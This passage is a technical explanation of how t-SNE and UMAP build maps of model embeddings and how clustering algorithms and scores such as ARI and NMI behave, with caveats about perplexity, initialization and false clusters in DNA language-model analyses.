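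Spectral clustering groups points in much the same way. It describes the neighbour graph by a matrix called the Laplacian, L = D − P, where P holds the affinities and D is a diagonal matrix of their row sums. An eigenvector of L assigns each point a number, and multiplying the vector by L only rescales it. If the graph consists of separate pieces, the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are constant on each piece, so points with equal numbers belong together. Repeating the linear step above, which is called power iteration, shrinks the contributions of the other eigenvectors fastest and leaves these. Cai and Ma proved that the early stage of t-SNE and power iteration become equivalent as the number of points grows, if the settings meet certain conditions. This explains how t-SNE can gather points into clusters without being given the number of clusters.

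It also explains two kinds of error. First, each clump ends this stage near the average of its members' starting positions, so a random start gives a random arrangement of clumps. Second, real groups usually have some links between them, and if the stage runs for too long, those links pull everything towards one point and the groups blur. Cai and Ma showed this with 1,600 images of the digits 2, 4, 6 and 8. The four groups were visible after 54 steps, which is about the square of the natural logarithm of the number of images. After 253 steps they were no longer visible, and the finished map had false clusters. The usual default is 250 steps, but Cai and Ma's analysis leaves out momentum, so their step counts do not transfer directly to standard software.

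When the exaggeration stops, repulsion becomes important again. Cai and Ma showed that the groups first push one another apart quickly, enlarging the map, and then settle while the program adjusts local positions. If two groups overlap when the expansion begins, repulsion from other groups can split them in the wrong place and create a false cluster. Running the program several times from different random starts helps detect these errors.

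The link between t-SNE and spectral clustering has limits. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) points out that the proofs assume an exaggeration proportional to the sample size n, whereas programs use 12 for any n. In the paper's experiments, the map just after early exaggeration differed considerably from the final one. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also cautions that the link concerns the early steps and does not make t-SNE a spectral method. Even so, *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) warns against using spectral clustering and t-SNE to confirm each other. If both find the same groups in a set of embeddings, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

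Exaggeration can also continue beyond the early stage. Böhm and colleagues applied it throughout their runs on the digits. A factor of 4 shrank the clusters, widened the white space and brought similar digits together (4, 7 and 9 in one area, 3, 5 and 8 in another). A factor of 30 joined all the clusters. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) describes a map of a million digits where a factor of 12 in the last 250 of 1,000 steps made the clusters easier to tell apart. The original affinities do not depend on this factor, so the white space on a map partly reflects a software setting.

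### What perplexity does to the same data

Van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that SNE is fairly robust to changes in perplexity and gave 5 to 50 as typical values. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tested this on small artificial data sets, most at several perplexities from 2 to 100.

When the data had two widely separated clusters, the map showed both at every perplexity from 5 to 50, though their shapes changed. At a perplexity of 2, small local variations dominated the map. At 100, the clusters merged because the perplexity was too high for the number of points. A point cannot have more effective neighbours than there are other points. Li and Mossel prove that for n points, if the perplexity is n − 1 or more, so that all affinities are equal, the best possible map puts every point in the same place.

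In their most instructive example, Wattenberg and colleagues applied t-SNE to 500 points drawn at random from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, so the data had no clusters. At perplexity 30, the map showed a fairly even cloud, which is a reasonable picture of such data. At perplexity 2, the same points appeared to form dramatic clusters.

The formulas probably explain this. Distances between such points average about 14, with a standard deviation of about 1, so a point's closest neighbours are only slightly closer than the rest. To reach a perplexity of 2, the program has to make the widths so narrow that a few neighbours hold nearly all the affinity. This leaves a graph of small, loosely connected pieces. Attraction tightens each piece, repulsion separates it from the others, and chance differences in distance become visible gaps. A researcher who tried several perplexities on model embeddings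 and kept the clearest map could easily publish a map with clumps like these.

t-SNE can also split real groups into fragments. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians. At perplexity 5, the map broke into many small fragments. A perplexity of 50 avoids most of them, but t-SNE can still obscure the overlap by pushing points that lie between the two groups towards the edge of one or the other. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how sensitive map positions are to tiny changes in the input, plotting this sensitivity against perplexity, and choosing a perplexity no lower than the bend where the curve levels off.

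Low perplexity can also split a large class. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), the default perplexity of 30 split each class of an eight-class data set into several subclusters. For one class, an automatic search estimated that linking its members as intended required a perplexity of 1,331. The search used the class labels, which is legitimate for studying the method. But if a researcher tunes the perplexity until promoters form one cluster on the map, that cluster is no longer much evidence about the model.

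High perplexity affects small groups in the same way as a large number of links does. At a perplexity of 30, each of the eight tRNA genes in the earlier example must have some affinity with other kinds of sequence. No single value suits groups of very different sizes.

A perplexity that works for one sample may not work for a larger one. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three clusters of 50 points each, two close together and one further away, and a perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well. When each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well. *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) still gives 30 as the default and 5 to 50 as the range, and notes that there is no principled way to find the best value. For embeddings, a sensible minimum is to draw the map at several perplexities, show all the maps, and distrust any group that appears only at the lowest perplexity.

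### Settings for large samples

Maps of sequence embeddings often contain tens of thousands of points, but the old defaults for perplexity and learning rate suit smaller samples. Kobak and Berens (2019) give the most practical advice in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*. They work with gene activity measurements, but they think their advice also applies to other data with groups inside larger groups, a structure that embeddings of genes or species may have.

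They set the learning rate to n/12 whenever that is more than the common default of 200. The theory of early exaggeration explains why the rate should grow with n. A point's affinities add up to about 1/n, so each early step moves it about αh/n of the way towards its neighbours. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that clusters contract at about this rate. With an exaggeration factor α of 12 and a learning rate h of 200, the fraction is 12 per cent for 20,000 points, and 250 steps are ample. For a million points it is 0.24 per cent, and without momentum a cluster would still have about 55 per cent of its starting width after 250 steps. The expansion would then begin before the groups had properly formed. A learning rate of n/12 keeps αh equal to n at any sample size. Going much higher is risky, since the early stage stops converging when αh exceeds roughly n.

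In Kobak and Berens's tests on 23,822 mouse brain cells, raising the learning rate preserved more of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, but the benefit levelled off at a rate of about n/10, where n is the number of cells. The learning rate had no effect on how well the map showed larger structures.

Perplexity did affect the larger structures. At perplexities of 20, 50 and 80, the maps of these cells looked similar and scattered related cell types among unrelated ones. At 238, which is 1 per cent of the sample size, related types came together but the map lost some fine detail. Kobak and Berens therefore combine affinities for two perplexities, 30 and n/100, when n/100 is much larger than 30. Together with starting positions from PCA, this gave good results at both scales, but computing time rose from about 30 seconds to about two minutes. The method can still misplace small groups. In another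 data set, of mouse retina cells, very rare but distinct types ended up in the middle of the map instead of at its edge.

For a sample of 60,000 DNA windows, these rules give a learning rate of 5,000 and perplexities of 30 and 600. The run should also continue until the points stop moving, because Wattenberg and colleagues found no number of steps that is enough for every data set. They stopped some runs after 10 to 120 steps and got clusters that had shrunk to lines or single points. Pinched shapes on a published map may therefore mean only that the run was too short.

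## Making a map with UMAP and choosing the settings

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also builds a neighbour graph and lays it out using attraction and repulsion. McInnes and colleagues derived it from algebraic topology, assuming that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface. They also describe it without topology, as a way to build and draw a weighted graph, and this description is enough to understand what UMAP does to a set of embeddings.

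### Weighting the neighbour graph

For each point i, the program finds the k nearest other points, where k is the setting called n_neighbors. It records the distance ρᵢ to the nearest one and gives the link from i to each neighbour j the weight

v(j|i) = exp(−max(0, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

It then searches for the scale σᵢ at which the k weights add up to log₂ k, a total McInnes and colleagues chose by experiment.

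Suppose a point has three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the nearest distance leaves 0, 1 and 2. With x = exp(−1/σ), the weights are 1, x and x², which must sum to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. This gives x ≈ 0.41 and σ ≈ 1.13, so the weights are about 1, 0.41 and 0.17. For neighbours at the same distances, t-SNE with a width of 1 gave affinities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. UMAP's weights fall more gently because they depend on the distance rather than its square.

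Neighbours at distances 101, 102 and 103 would get the same three weights as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3, because UMAP subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance from each. Neighbours at 2, 4 and 6 would also get those weights, because σ would double. Like t-SNE's affinities, the weights therefore don't show how dense each region is. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so even a sequence unlike anything else in the sample has one link of full strength.

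The two directions of a link can have different weights. The program combines them with a "fuzzy union":

vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) v(i|j)

If the two weights were the probabilities of two independent events, the combined weight would be the probability that at least one of them happens. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. A link of weight 1 from one point to another stays at 1 even if the second point does not list the first as a neighbour, whereas t-SNE's averaging would halve it.

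### The map and the stated loss

On the map, two points at distance d have the similarity

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a d^(2b))

UMAP chooses a and b to fit this curve as closely as possible to one that equals 1 up to a distance called min_dist and then falls as exp(−(d − min_dist)). With the default min_dist of 0.1, a is about 1.58 and b about 0.89. Setting both to 1 would give t-SNE's curve. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP does not divide the similarities by their total.

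The stated loss is a cross-entropy, which treats each pair of points as a separate yes-or-no question about whether a link exists:

C = Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))]

The first part of C pulls linked points together, and the second pushes apart points with weak links or none. C is lowest when every w equals its v. In the example, that would put the three neighbours at map distances of 0, 0.94 and 1.88, so the map would show which neighbour is closest. The second part should also keep unrelated points apart, because an unlinked pair close enough to have w = 0.5 adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to C.

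### Negative sampling changes the loss

A sample of 20,000 sequences has about 200 million pairs, too many to compute all the repulsions at every step, so UMAP uses a shortcut called negative sampling. On each pass through the graph, it selects each link with a probability equal to the link's weight. It pulls the two ends of a selected link together, then pushes one end away from five randomly chosen points. The learning rate falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the run.

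Random sampling often gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of a sum. Here it does not, because the program never scales the few sampled repulsions up to stand for the millions it skips. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the procedure minimises on average. Attraction keeps its weight of vᵢⱼ, but the weight of repulsion changes from 1 − vᵢⱼ to

(sᵢ + sⱼ) m / 2n

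where sᵢ is the sum of point i's link weights, m is the number of random points per link and n is the sample size. (Strictly, the sampled moves do not correspond to any loss unless the random points also move. Adding that step hardly changes the maps.)

With the default settings, s is close to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 and m is 5, so for 20,000 sequences the repulsive weight is about 0.001. The best similarity for a linked pair is then v/(v + 0.001) instead of v. For weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17, this gives 0.999, 0.998 and 0.994, so all three neighbours should be within about 0.05 of the point. The weights still determine how often the program pulls each linked pair together, but they have almost no effect on how close the pair should be.

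Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this on gene activity in cells from worm embryos. The average value of 1 − v was 0.9999, while the largest repulsive weight in the effective loss was 0.0043. They then inverted the weights, so that each cell's farthest listed neighbour had the strongest link, and got a similar map. A UMAP layout, like a t-SNE layout, seems to depend mostly on the neighbour graph and little on the formula for the weights.

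When given 1,000 points from a flat ring, UMAP squeezed the ring's width almost to a line, even though there were no dimensions to remove and the map started at the correct positions. The loss that UMAP is said to minimise was about 70,200 for this map, higher than the 63,000 for a layout with all the points infinitely far apart, so UMAP had clearly not minimised it. On the worm data, one cell type formed a thin strand on the UMAP map but varied in two directions on a PCA plot. Thin strands on a map of sequence embeddings may arise in the same way, so they do not by themselves show that the model has arranged the sequences along a single line.

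Böhm and colleagues wrote a version of UMAP that computes the repulsion between every pair of points. On 70,000 handwritten digits, UMAP's stated loss gave a map in which repulsion dominated, and they had to cut the repulsion to a ten-thousandth to get something like an ordinary UMAP map. They call UMAP's compact clusters a "serendipitous consequence" of negative sampling. They criticize the usual explanation of the maps, not the maps themselves. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that UMAP works well because using five random points per link happens to make total attraction and total repulsion similar.

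### From t-SNE to Laplacian eigenmaps

If the weights matter little, the balance of forces should explain most of the difference between UMAP and t-SNE. Böhm and colleagues tested this by comparing UMAP with t-SNE at different levels of exaggeration, which strengthens attraction. UMAP's maps resembled t-SNE maps with an exaggeration factor of about 4, and those from ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks, resembled t-SNE maps with a factor of about 30. As the factor grows without limit, the t-SNE map approaches that of Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that takes its coordinates from eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering.

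They also measured how many of a point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its 15 nearest on the map. These are the results for the digits:

| Exaggeration in t-SNE | Similar method | Share of neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard t-SNE | 0.34 |
| 4 | UMAP | 0.12 |
| 30 | ForceAtlas2 | 0.06 |

More attraction loses local detail but can show continuous structure better. In a simulation, Böhm and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of 20 Gaussians spaced along a line in 50 dimensions, with only a few links between adjacent groups. From a random start, standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but lost their order. Multiplying the attraction by 30 recovered the line, but the clusters almost disappeared. A researcher who saw only one of these maps could report either 20 groups or a continuum, and would miss part of the structure.

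*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) explains the same difference through the total by which t-SNE divides its map similarities. Noise-contrastive estimation, a sampling method, can learn this total and gives maps close to t-SNE's. Negative sampling in effect fixes the total at the number of pairs divided by m. For the 70,000 digits that is about 490 million, while t-SNE's total is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points, or 3.5 to 7 million. The similarities on the map have to grow to match the larger total, so linked points move closer together. The paper makes the total a setting that moves a map gradually from t-SNE to UMAP and beyond, and recommends looking at several maps made with different values.

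The wide gaps between the six clusters of organisms on the GENERator map are partly a product of UMAP. t-SNE would probably have placed the clusters closer together using the same graph.

### When attraction pushes points apart

Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, looked at what a single pull does to two linked points. At learning rate λ, it multiplies the gap between them by |1 − 2λg|, where

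g = 2ab d^(2b−2) / (1 + a d^(2b))

With UMAP's default a and b and a learning rate of 1, an attractive step moves two points farther apart if they start less than 1.07 apart, because they overshoot each other. Points that start 2 apart end up about 0.5 apart, but points that start 0.5 apart end up 1.74 apart. At a learning rate of 0.1, points that start 0.5 apart move closer, to 0.28.

This is why UMAP has to reduce its learning rate during the run. On the digits, the average map distance between neighbours was 0.56 with the usual reduction and 1.71 with a constant rate, which gave fuzzy clusters. Fuzzy edges on a UMAP map may therefore come from the learning rate rather than from a gradual transition in the embeddings.

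Attraction is also weak at long range. A pull at full learning rate closes 75 per cent of the gap at a distance of 2, but only 3.5 per cent at a distance of 10, so two halves of a group that start on opposite sides of the map may never come together.

Islam and Fleischer also changed attraction and repulsion separately, and concluded that attraction mainly governs whether clusters form, while repulsion governs their spacing. When they lowered b to 0.4 in the attraction curve alone, some digit clusters split into smaller ones. They caution that these smaller clusters may be real subgroups or only fragments.

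### Is UMAP spectral clustering?

In *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, Yang (2026) argues that UMAP's negative sampling is a form of contrastive learning, and that contrastive learning on a graph is equivalent to spectral clustering. If so, the clusters on a UMAP map would be spectral clusters. Böhm and colleagues make a weaker claim, placing UMAP somewhere between t-SNE and a spectral method.

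The argument about the attractive loss holds for a Gaussian. If the map similarity were exp(−d²/2τ), its negative logarithm would be d²/2τ, so the attractive loss would be a weighted sum of squared distances between linked points. Laplacian eigenmaps minimises the same sum, under a constraint that keeps the points from collapsing into one.

Instead of a Gaussian, UMAP uses a curve that becomes a Cauchy curve when b is set to 1. A linked pair then contributes log(1 + ad²), which is close to ad² only when ad² is much smaller than 1. Yang says ad² is that small for neighbours on a well-optimised map, but Islam and Fleischer's measurements suggest that it often is not. At their average distance of 0.56, with a = 1.58, ad² is 0.50 and the true value is 0.40. At a distance of 2, ad² is 6.3 and the true value is 2.0. Such distances are not rare, since the standard deviation was 1.70.

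The error matters most for stretched links. In a spectral layout, the pull on a link keeps growing with its length, but in UMAP with these values it weakens beyond a length of about 0.8. UMAP can therefore stretch a few links between two groups and leave a gap.

The repulsive part fits less well. The theorem that Yang invokes concerns InfoNCE, a standard contrastive-learning loss that takes, for each point, the logarithm of a sum over all the others. UMAP instead adds up a separate logarithm for each pair. Yang acknowledges the difference but argues that both terms prevent collapse. They do, but the results of Böhm and colleagues show that changing only the strength of repulsion can turn a spectral layout into a t-SNE map. The theorem also uses UMAP's stated loss, not the one that negative sampling minimises. And Yang equates negative sampling with noise-contrastive estimation, although Damrich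 and colleagues had shown that the two lead to different maps.

The theorem for InfoNCE comes from Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*. Yang credits it to HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), but their result, in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, is about a different loss, which they designed for the purpose. Both Tan and colleagues and Yang define spectral clustering broadly, as minimising the weighted sum of squared distances plus any regularising term. By that definition SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, would also be spectral clustering, because it uses a Gaussian on the map. With an arbitrary regularising term, the solution no longer has to consist of eigenvectors.

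Yang's result is exact for UMAP's default starting positions, which come from eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian. A fairer summary than Yang's title seems to be that UMAP starts from a spectral solution and then changes it considerably. Even so, agreement between UMAP and spectral clustering is weak confirmation, as it is for t-SNE, with the added problem that UMAP starts from a spectral layout.

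### n_neighbors and min_dist

The n_neighbors setting changes the graph itself. The reference software counts each point as its own first neighbour, so the default of 15 links each point to 14 others. McInnes and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between fine detail at low values and large-scale structure at high ones. Low values can also break the graph into disconnected pieces.

They illustrate the risk with points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, which have no real clusters. At low values of n_neighbors, UMAP turned chance variations in the sample into visible structure, much as t-SNE does at a perplexity of 2. High values are a problem for rare classes. With n_neighbors at 100, at least 92 of the 99 links from each of the eight tRNA genes in the earlier example would go to other kinds of sequence. As with perplexity, it is sensible to compare maps at several values,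 such as 15, 50 and 200.

Changing min_dist alters only a and b, not the graph. McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic. Higher values spread the points out so they overlap less. Lower values should pack them more tightly, but when Islam and Fleischer reduced min_dist from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.0001, the digit clusters hardly became more compact. Either way, the tightness of a cluster on the map does not measure how similar its sequences are.

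### Starting positions and random seeds

For some years, many biologists preferred UMAP to t-SNE because it seemed to preserve the overall arrangement of clusters better and to give more repeatable maps. Becht and colleagues had reported both advantages in 2019. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, noticed that the comparison had started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from a spectral layout. They repeated it with both kinds of start for each method, on the same three sets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells.

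To measure the overall arrangement, they correlated distances between cells in the original space with distances on the map. To measure repeatability, they mapped random subsets of 200,000 cells and correlated the coordinates with those on the full map. Each entry below gives the results for the three data sets in the same order:

| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
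| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The starting positions made much more difference than the method. Kobak and Linderman conclude that there is no evidence that UMAP itself preserves the overall arrangement better than t-SNE, and the results support this. On the third data set, UMAP's repeatability was only 0.49 even with a spectral start, while t-SNE reached 0.92, though neither method reproduced distances well. They add that modern t-SNE programs are about as fast as UMAP, so UMAP's reputation for speed is out of date.

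They also mapped 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP a tangle with several tears. From an informed start, both drew a closed loop. The tears show how a bad start can create clusters. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a case in real data, where UMAP was run on blood cells from a random start. The map split the natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, into two groups on opposite sides of another cluster. These groups shared many neighbours in the original space, so the gap between them was false.

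The random seed matters most when the starting positions are random. Islam and Fleischer ran UMAP 100 times with a PCA start and 100 times with random starts, then compared the maps by Procrustes distance, which is 0 if two maps match exactly after shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling. With a PCA start, the average distance was 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for newsgroup posts. With random starts, it was 0.78 and 0.24. The distances with a PCA start are not zero because the seed still affects which links and random points the program samples.

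A PCA or spectral start might impose an arrangement on the map. Kobak and Berens considered this objection for t-SNE and replied that a random start also imposes an arrangement, but a meaningless one. They also found that a PCA start did not make the final solution worse. These are good reasons to use an informed start, but doing so limits what the arrangement can show. If a map of DNA embeddings places the plant cluster next to the fungal one, the two may already have been adjacent in the PCA plot, and t-SNE or UMAP may have left them there. Comparing the map with a plot of its starting positions shows how much of the arrangement was there from the beginning. A few runs from random starts can then show which clusters form without an informed start, although a group that splits in some of these runs may still be a single group in the original space.

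## Finding the clusters

A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings by a fixed rule, so other researchers can repeat the result. But each algorithm tends to find groups of a certain kind, and each has a setting that largely determines how many groups it finds.

### Four algorithms

| Algorithm | Takes in | Groups it favours | What fixes the number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Vectors | Round, with similar spreads | k, the number itself |
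| Hierarchical clustering | Distances between pairs | Depends on the linkage rule | The height at which the analyst cuts the tree |
| HDBSCAN | Vectors or distances | Dense regions of any shape | The minimum cluster size, indirectly |
| Leiden | A neighbour graph | Densely linked groups of any shape | The resolution, indirectly |

k-means places k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It tries to minimise the inertia, the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres μⱼ:

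Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Suppose six embeddings have one number each. Three promoters lie at 1, 2 and 4, and three coding sequences at 6, 7 and 8. If the two centres start at 1 and 8, k-means finds the two classes, with an inertia of 6.7. If they start at 1 and 6, it stops with the promoter at 4 grouped with the coding sequences, and the inertia is 9.25. Analysts therefore usually run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest inertia. *Clustering*, a guide in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, also warns that inertia suits elongated or irregular groups poorly.

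Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Most versions have no overall objective and make the best merge available at each step. Average linkage measures closeness by the average distance between members. In the example, the promoter at 4 is on average 2.5 from the other promoters and 3 from the coding sequences, so it joins the promoters. Single linkage uses only the closest pair, which gives a tie here because 4 is as far from 2 as from 6. Single linkage can follow long, curved groups, but a few stray points between two groups can make it join them.

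HDBSCAN developed from DBSCAN. DBSCAN counts a point as a core point if enough others lie within a fixed radius, and joins core points within that radius of each other. The radius is hard to choose. Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, give an example with two groups of three points. At a radius of 0.75, DBSCAN merges the groups, and at 0.74 it labels one group as noise.

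HDBSCAN considers all radii at once. It first replaces the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: the distance itself and each point's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour. This moves points in sparse regions farther from everything else. It then links all the points into a tree with the smallest possible total length and removes links, starting with the longest. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) points out that this would be single-linkage clustering without the adjustment for sparse regions.

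As the links disappear, the tree breaks into pieces, and HDBSCAN ignores pieces below the minimum size. It gives each remaining piece C a stability score:

S(C) = Σ (λₓ − λ_C)

Here λ is 1 divided by the distance at which the program is cutting, λ_C is its value when the piece first appears, and λₓ is its value when point x drops out of the piece or the piece splits. The program chooses the non-overlapping pieces with the highest total stability and labels all other points as noise.

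The Leiden algorithm works on a graph and needs no coordinates. It usually maximises modularity:

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − γ (K_c/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the graph, L_c is the number inside cluster c, and K_c is the number of link ends at the cluster's points. The second term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the cluster by chance, multiplied by the resolution γ. A higher γ penalises large clusters more, so the algorithm produces more, smaller clusters. It moves points between clusters as long as this raises Q, then treats each cluster as a single point and repeats.

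*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduced the Leiden algorithm as a replacement for the Louvain algorithm. In the paper's tests, up to 25 per cent of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were disconnected. The paper proves that Leiden's clusters are always connected, but they may still not be well separated from one another.

### Scoring a clustering

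The poorer k-means result can illustrate the three usual scores. Its clusters are {1, 2} and {4, 6, 7, 8}, so one promoter is in the wrong group.

The silhouette score needs no labels. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, and

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For the promoter at 4, a is 3 and b is 2.5, so s is −0.17. The average over all six points is 0.56, compared with 0.61 for the correct grouping. The score favours compact, round clusters. It applies only to the space in which the analyst measured the distances, so a high score computed from map coordinates does not show that the clusters are well separated in the original embeddings.

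The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares a clustering with known labels, or with another clustering, by counting pairs of points. The six points make 15 pairs. Six pairs share a class, seven share a cluster and four share both. By chance, 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs would share both, so

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / ((6 + 7)/2 − 2.8) = 0.32

A perfect match scores 1, and random groupings average 0. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, here 10 of 15, and it can greatly overstate how well they match. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) reports a Rand index of 0.983 between its 46 clusters of mouse brain cells and the 133 original ones, but two random groupings into 46 and 133 equal clusters would score about 0.97.

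Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. In the example, the class has an entropy of 1 bit, the cluster has an entropy of 0.92 bits, and their mutual information is 0.46 bits. Dividing that by the average of the two entropies gives an NMI of 0.48. Some researchers divide by the larger entropy instead, which gives 0.46.

NMI has no correction for chance, and it penalises extra clusters even when they are pure. If an algorithm divides two equal classes into eight equal clusters, each containing only one class, the shared information is 1 bit and the average entropy is 2 bits, so the NMI is 0.5. An NMI is hard to interpret without knowing the number of clusters.

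### Where to cluster

An analyst can run these algorithms on the original vectors (perhaps after PCA), on a UMAP projection with five to ten dimensions, or on the two-dimensional map. Many text researchers choose the UMAP projection. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a popular pipeline for sorting documents into topics. A language model embeds each document, UMAP reduces the number of dimensions, HDBSCAN clusters the results, and the program lists the most distinctive words in each cluster. The default is five dimensions. According to BERTopic's *Hyperparameter Tuning* guide, HDBSCAN works poorly with many more, and far fewer keep too little information. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) uses 15.

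The case for projecting first is that density is hard to detect in many dimensions. Grootendorst cites the finding that, as dimensions increase, the distance to a point's nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest. UMAP's guide *Using UMAP for Clustering* shows the practical effect on 70,000 handwritten digits:

| Method | Space | ARI with the digit labels | Share of points clustered |
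|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Original, 784 dimensions | 0.37 | 100% |
| HDBSCAN | PCA, 50 dimensions | 0.05 | 17% |
| HDBSCAN | UMAP, 2 dimensions | 0.92 | 99% |

The middle row is better than it looks, because the ARI counts all the noise points as one extra cluster. Among the points HDBSCAN clustered, the ARI was 0.998. HDBSCAN left most images unclustered in 50 dimensions, but on the map it clustered nearly all of them, with a few more mistakes.

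Herrmann and colleagues also found large gains from projecting, but they reject the usual explanation that distances lose their contrast in high dimensions. That happens only when the data have no well-separated groups. In one test, they drew three clusters whose centres were 0.5 apart in every coordinate, and DBSCAN did better with 1,000 coordinates than with 100. In 100 dimensions, two points from the same cluster are typically 14.1 apart and two from neighbouring clusters 15.0, with a standard deviation of about 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the distances are 44.7 and 47.4, with the same standard deviation. The extra dimensions helped because each added a little signal, whereas dimensions that add only noise make clustering worse.

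The case against projecting is that the clusters inherit the projection's distortions. UMAP's own guide warns of false tears that split a real group. When Herrmann and colleagues joined two clusters by a thin bridge of points, UMAP broke the bridge with the number of neighbours set to either 15 or 505. UMAP also pulled outliers and scattered noise into the nearest cluster, which defeats much of the purpose of using HDBSCAN. Projecting did not help when two clusters overlapped heavily, and on one such data set it lowered DBSCAN's best ARI from 0.36 to 0.29.

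Using more than two dimensions relieves some of the crowding. On a difficult artificial data set with seven clusters, DBSCAN recovered all seven from a three-dimensional UMAP projection but not from a two-dimensional one. But a projection to five or ten dimensions comes from the same neighbour graph and the same forces as a two-dimensional map, so it can also contain false gaps.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the neighbour graph, which an analyst can use without projecting the data. On measurements of 150 iris flowers, DBSCAN's best ARI was 0.75 on the original data, 0.88 on UMAP's graph weights and 0.89 on the full projection. The layout step mainly made DBSCAN's radius easier to choose, by widening the range that gave the best result from 0.60–0.61 to 0.67–4.82. On the digits, Coda and colleagues reduced the images to 50 dimensions with PCA, then ran Leiden on a neighbour graph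 with the resolution chosen to give ten clusters. The Rand index was 0.989, which for ten classes of equal size corresponds to an ARI of about 0.94, slightly better than HDBSCAN on the map.

The best default for interpreting a model is therefore probably to run Leiden on the neighbour graph and use the map only to display the result. Text benchmarks give some reason to consider clustering the projected vectors as well. In the *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024), UMAP raised the scores of k-means and hierarchical clustering by about 13 to 15 per cent, while PCA gave the worst results by far. But those scores measure how well the clusters match known topics, not how well they are separated in the original vectors.

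#### Phenformer and SpliceBERT

Träuble, Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models*, ran HDBSCAN on two-dimensional UMAP coordinates. Their model, Phenformer, predicts a person's risk of a disease from 88 million bases of DNA. For each diagnosed person in the test set, they computed how strongly predicted gene activity in different cell types influenced the prediction. They reduced these attributions to two dimensions with UMAP, then set the minimum cluster size to 5 per cent of the diagnosed people, which is about 45 of the 909 psoriasis patients.

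They interpret the clusters as possible disease subtypes because rates of other illnesses differed between them. One psoriasis cluster, for example, had more dermatitis. Those other diagnoses were not used in the clustering, so the differences are some evidence that positions on the map are medically meaningful, but not that the patients fall into separate subtypes. If dermatitis risk rises smoothly across the patients, splitting them at any point will give groups with different rates. It is also unclear which people HDBSCAN clustered, since the methods section includes an equal number of undiagnosed people and the figure caption excludes them. Clustering the attributions before the projection would be a useful check. The team did run HDBSCAN on principal components in another part of the study, to group people by ancestry.

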